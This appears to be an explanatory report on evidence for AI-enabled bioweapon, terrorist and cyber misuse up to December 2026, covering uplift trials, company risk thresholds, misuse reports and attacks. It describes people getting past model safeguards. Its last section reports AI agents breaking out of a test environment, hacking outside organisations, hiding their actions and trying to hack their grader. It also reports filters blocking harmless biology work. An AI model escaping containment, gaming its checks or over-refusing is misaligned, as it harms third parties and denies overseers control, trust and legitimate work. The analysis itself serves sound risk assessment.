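The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* (June 2026) cites only the lab leaders' open letter on DNA orders, not a trial. In the full text, published in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the signatories claim that AI outperforms virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures. They do not mention amateurs, and they call the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed", a qualification missing from The Decoder's article.

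### Is everything already on Google?

Sceptics thought that models added nothing to Google, and Amodei disagreed. The internet-only groups make it possible to check who was right.

Amodei was right that AI helps people answer questions better than the internet alone does. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices restricted to the internet had ample time and the same search engines as those with AI, but they were only about a quarter as accurate. Even if every fact was online, they often could not find and combine the right ones. The expert virologists could also search the web during their test, and the best models still beat nearly all of them.

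The sceptics have a better case in the laboratory. Five novices finished the core sequence using search engines, videos and textbooks, and the group with AI had no more finishers. More than 90% of both groups failed, which is evidence against the assumption that information, whether from Google or a model, is the main barrier. Amodei's forecast depends on that assumption. A lack of practical skill seems to have held most participants back, at least among untrained people using the models of mid-2025.

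### What the companies concluded

Companies have to decide which safeguards a model needs before they release it, and they have leaned towards caution. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3, saying it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with a basic scientific background develop weapons. In July, OpenAI gave its ChatGPT agent a "High" rating for biology, which it also called a precaution. It said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

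Neither company had shown that a novice could make a weapon with its model. A precautionary rule takes effect when a company cannot rule out a danger, and a trial with ten people in each group can rule out little. Uncertain results alone could therefore raise a model's rating. This is a sensible way to choose safeguards, because proof might come only from a disaster, but it means the ratings are weak evidence that the models have the dangerous ability.

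Anthropic's claims became firmer in 2026. It now uses two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, Anthropic judged that the model had CB-1 capabilities, rather than saying only that it could not rule them out. This is close to what Amodei had forecast, but Anthropic inferred it from its own tests, not from observing novices do the work. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also placed that model above CB-1 and below CB-2.

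It has become harder to judge whether models reach the higher threshold, CB-2. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it decided that the model fell short of CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic then changed the threshold in August, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), so its verdicts before and after that month are not strictly comparable. In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 was still below CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have met the threshold, and doubted that its method would catch a sudden jump in advance.

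An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, also accepts Anthropic's conclusion but criticises how the company reached it. The decision depended heavily on the subjective views of a few experts, and only three assessed the help the model gave with chemical weapons. Anthropic had also disclosed no independent check of its chemical and biological findings, though it had given outsiders access for other risks. A company that tests its own product has an obvious interest in staying below a threshold that would oblige it to do more. Still, *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic introduced protections related to CB-2 for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without concluding that the models had crossed that threshold.

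Those protections also block some legitimate work. Anthropic offers its strongest model in two forms, Fable for everyone and Mythos for approved organisations, which get looser restrictions on biology. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic reduced the number of blocked biology requests to Fable 5 by about 85%, because the filters were stopping too much harmless work. Fable still refused sensitive work in virology and toxicology.

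### Safeguards and open-weight models

Amodei's 2023 warning applied to a world without adequate safeguards. Hong and colleagues had switched the filters off, so safeguards cannot explain why their AI group did no better on the core sequence. Even without filters, the models of mid-2025 did not turn many novices into competent laboratory workers.

Zhang and colleagues left the models' safeguards on, and 89.6% of participants still reported little difficulty getting information that could be relevant to misuse. This does not prove that the models would have helped with a weapon, because a filter is less likely to block a harmless test question than a request from an attacker.

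Open-weight models offer a more direct test, because researchers can compare the same model before and after someone removes its safeguards. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models…* (2023), Gopal and colleagues asked volunteers to pose as attackers and put openly malicious questions to two versions of Meta's Llama 2. The original usually refused, while the altered version gave some volunteers nearly all the key information they were looking for. This supports Amodei's view that safeguards on an open model offer little protection. But the study had no internet-only group, so it does not show how much the model helped beyond what a search engine offers.

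Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology, to estimate the worst case. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues report that the altered model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, one of the models the novices in the laboratory trial could use. An attacker with an altered gpt-oss would therefore probably have gained no more than those novices did.

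That reassurance lasts only while open models cannot help a novice through the practical work. If an open model reaches the ability that Anthropic attributed to Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic's filters will not limit what people can do with that model. Outsiders may also have little warning. The Future of Life Institute compared seven AI developers in 2025 and credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial. The other six included DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI, which had all released open-weight models.

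## Attacks and accidents on record up to December 2026

By 5 December 2026, no publicly documented biological attack involving AI had killed anyone. AI had played some part in dozens of violent plots and attacks, and in a great many computer break-ins. Its part was often small, and people still disagree about its role in several well-known cases.

### Biology

The clearest case of a would-be poisoner consulting a chatbot comes from India. In November 2025, police in Gujarat arrested a doctor from Hyderabad and two other men, accusing them of planning to poison crowds with ricin on behalf of a branch of Islamic State. According to Indago's *Assessment of Disrupted ISKP-Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025), the doctor had used ChatGPT and ordinary search engines to research materials and suppliers. A handler abroad had given him detailed instructions, but he had not yet isolated the toxin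 when police caught him. India's National Investigation Agency charged all three men in May 2026 (News On AIR, *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot*, 2026).

ChatGPT seems to have saved the doctor some searching, but the evidence even for that is thin. It comes from a report that Indago, which sells software for drafting intelligence reports, produced from news articles in under two hours. Alexe (2026), in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*, also describes the doctor's use of a chatbot but relies on Indago. She adds that researchers have recorded more than 40 ricin plots and incidents since the late 1970s, and that none caused mass casualties, generally because the plotters made only crude preparations. The Hyderabad plot failed in much the same way as those that came before chatbots.

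Anthropic has reported cases involving more capable people. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described five cases in which working scientists used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The Associated Press wrote that Anthropic had "blocked efforts by bad actors", in a story that ran as ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Anthropic's own account is less reassuring:

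- Its filters blocked requests for help with a grant application for research, at a military institute, that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous. The platform that had passed on the requests began sending such questions to other companies' more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator was back within days, and Claude later helped to edit material from the same research.
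- A researcher planning experiments on bird flu could get help only from Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judged that this help was mostly clerical.
- Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application about the family of viruses that includes smallpox in about an hour. The filters did not stop it.
- Two projects on venoms and toxins also went largely unblocked until Anthropic banned the accounts for evading its regional restrictions. It had designed its filters to keep novices away from known weapons, and research of this kind can also lead to painkillers.

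Anthropic did not claim that any of the scientists meant harm, or treat the cases as a sign of an imminent attack. It withheld the names of the countries and institutions, so outsiders cannot check its interpretation. Unlike the lone amateur whom Amodei feared, the scientists had training, colleagues and apparently laboratories. The cases are therefore better evidence that AI could speed up a state's research than that it could turn a novice into an attacker. Anthropic can see only how people use its own models, and no company has such records for someone who runs an open-weight model at home.

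### How much a quiet period proves

Amodei's prediction window began on 25 July 2025, and no major biological attack occurred in the about 1.4 years between then and early December 2026. How much this proves depends on how likely an attack was. If the chance of an attack is *p* each year, the probability of no attack in 1.4 years is (1 − *p*) raised to the power 1.4. The rates below are illustrative, not anyone's estimates.

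| Yearly chance of a major attack | Probability of 1.4 years without one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99% |
| 5% | 93% |
| 50% | 38% |
| 90% | 4% |

If someone in July 2025 thought yearly risks of 1% and 5% were equally plausible, the quiet period since then should have lowered their probability for the 5% figure only slightly, from 50% to just under 49%. If the choice had been between 1% and 50%, the probability of the higher figure should have fallen from 50% to about 28%. The lack of attacks is therefore evidence against very high estimates but barely helps distinguish between low ones. It would take about 63 years without an attack for a yearly risk of 5% to look as unlikely as a yearly risk of 90% does now.

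The calculation assumes that the risk stays constant and that people would recognise an attack. Amodei expects the risk to grow as models improve. If so, the early months are an even weaker guide to the later ones. Anthropic points out that some deliberate releases would be hard to distinguish from natural outbreaks. Failed plots may be more informative than the absence of successful ones, because there are enough failed plots to show whether plotters are getting further than they used to.

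### Other violence

In July 2025 Jonathan Hall, the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, knew of only one case in which a chatbot had discussed planning an attack with someone, according to LADbible journalist Nair. In that case, Jaswant Singh Chail took a crossbow to Windsor Castle in 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II, after discussing the idea with a chatbot, but he killed nobody. Hall acknowledged that the lack of other attacks "could suggest the whole issue is overblown".

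A year later the count was much higher. Adam Hadley, who runs the monitoring group Tech Against Terrorism, wrote that it had recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as "an operational assistant". The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths, according to his words as quoted in WaterISAC's *CTC Sentinel* (2026). Given that total, none of them is likely to have been a mass-casualty event. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, counted only plots in Europe and North America and found at least eleven since the start of 2025, according to its *"Tell me how to make a bomb" Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026). The report opens with the case of a teenager whom police arrested in Montreal in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack, allegedly with AI's help.

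These figures count deaths in attacks where the attackers got some help from AI, whether or not that help caused the deaths. In January 2025, for example, police in Las Vegas said that a soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel had asked ChatGPT about explosives. He was the only person who died. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings. If that is right, he would probably have found the same facts with a search engine. Chatbots have also become a common way to look things up, so more attackers will consult them even if they gain nothing from doing so. The rise from one case to more than 30 also partly reflects different definitions, since Hall's count left out the Las Vegas explosion.

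Better evidence of deliberate, organised use comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. They told her that both of the group's main factions had special AI units. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that the units used chatbots to plan attacks, build more powerful explosives, maintain weapons and avoid detection, and that Islamic State had sent people to teach commanders how to get past the safeguards. One faction used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that its fighters could cross trenches, and 18 of them died in training.

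Some of the former members said Boko Haram had once considered mass-casualty weapons, but Juelich found that its use of AI "remains conventional". Her interviewees were last involved in 2024, according to ADF Magazine, so they were describing much weaker models than those of 2026. Their accounts also cannot show how many deaths AI added, because the group killed many people long before it used chatbots.

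Safeguards would not have stopped all of this help. Hadley wrote in CTC Sentinel (2026) that his group asked AI models for help with terrorism, and that nearly a third of the answers would have been of meaningful use to an attacker. ICCT describes the same result as a third of the models giving such help, but Hadley's figure is a share of answers, not of models. The test did not measure whether anyone could do more with the answers than with a search engine.

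AI may have helped engineers more than it helped terrorists. Anthropic described a cell in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of human programmers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the requests. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell put a working weapon into service.

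Military strikes are the hardest events to classify. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Israel's army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told him they had often spent only about 20 seconds on a target before approving it. The army denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The bombing of Gaza killed far more than 100 people, but the extent to which software chose the targets remains disputed, and nobody has established how many of the dead would have lived without the software. Lavender was also a state's system, whereas the lab leaders' warnings about misuse mostly concern what AI could enable people without a state's resources to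 do. No mass-casualty attack by such people has been credibly attributed to AI.

### Cyberattacks

Evidence that AI is helping attackers is much stronger in computer security. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude against about 30 companies and government agencies around the world. It said they very likely belonged to a Chinese state-sponsored group, according to ABC7 Los Angeles. Claude did much of the work on its own. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen state spies, criminals and lone activists use AI in the same way. A group it linked to Russian intelligence targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government. Suspected members of the criminal collective ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers,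 with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

Anthropic claimed that a year earlier such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators. In a review of 832 accounts it banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic also found people using AI in the later, more complex stages of attacks. Both support Amodei's 2023 prediction about cyber misuse. They are weaker evidence that beginners can now do serious damage, because Anthropic had no comparison group working without AI and several of the hackers were already skilled. The cases it described involved theft, spying and extortion, but no deaths.

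The number of attacks then rose sharply. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according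 to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

The most expensive incident was the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Binance's own investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews, and found that the thieves had hijacked one of the company's AI tools. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that nothing else about the theft was new or needed AI. On his account, the AI tool was a weak point in Binance's defences rather than something that made the thieves more skilled.

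In November, computer failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency within a week. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures, although many people suspected AI (Associated Press, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, 2026). AI may have contributed indirectly, because organisations have been hurrying to repair software flaws that AI found, and hasty repairs can break things. The US director of national intelligence gave that explanation for the National Security Agency's failure.

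None of these incidents clearly amounts to the "world-shaking" cyberattack that Altman called "totally possible" in April 2026. The flight grounding disrupted the most people but was apparently not an attack. The Binance theft was an attack on a single company, and the loss was about 6% of the MIT FutureTech survey's $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe. Neither Altman nor Axios defined "world-shaking", so someone with a lower standard could disagree. Read literally, "this year" ended on 31 December, but if it meant twelve months from the interview, it runs until April 2027. Even if nothing worse happens by then, Altman will not have been wrong, because he said only that such an attack was possible. His milder forecast of significant cyber threats within a year had already come true by the autumn.

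### AI agents acting without instruction

People chose the targets in all of the attacks described so far. In July 2026, however, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part and tried to hide what they had done, according to ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026). The agents were trying to complete the test, and nobody had told them to attack the company.

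Amodei acknowledged that the attack hurt no one and did very little economic damage, but he was alarmed that the agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system grading them. He reasoned that a more capable swarm with the same disposition could have caused a catastrophe, and he expected capability to rise quickly. He also rejected the idea that the failure was OpenAI's alone.

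Other companies' disclosures support his point. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic revealed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during tests, and Meta reported a similar case in August, according to ABC7 Los Angeles. But the conditions were unusual. ABC News notes that the companies had deliberately removed safeguards in all of these tests, and that Anthropic's and Meta's models already had internet access, in some cases by mistake.

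Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology told ABC News that vague instructions might next send a swarm against hospitals. Sauvik Das, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University, thought existential risk gets more media hype than its likelihood deserves. The Hugging Face attack supports part of each view. It showed that agents can do serious wrong with no malicious person behind them, but not that they could take over the internet. That part of Amodei's warning depends on models nobody had yet tested in this way.
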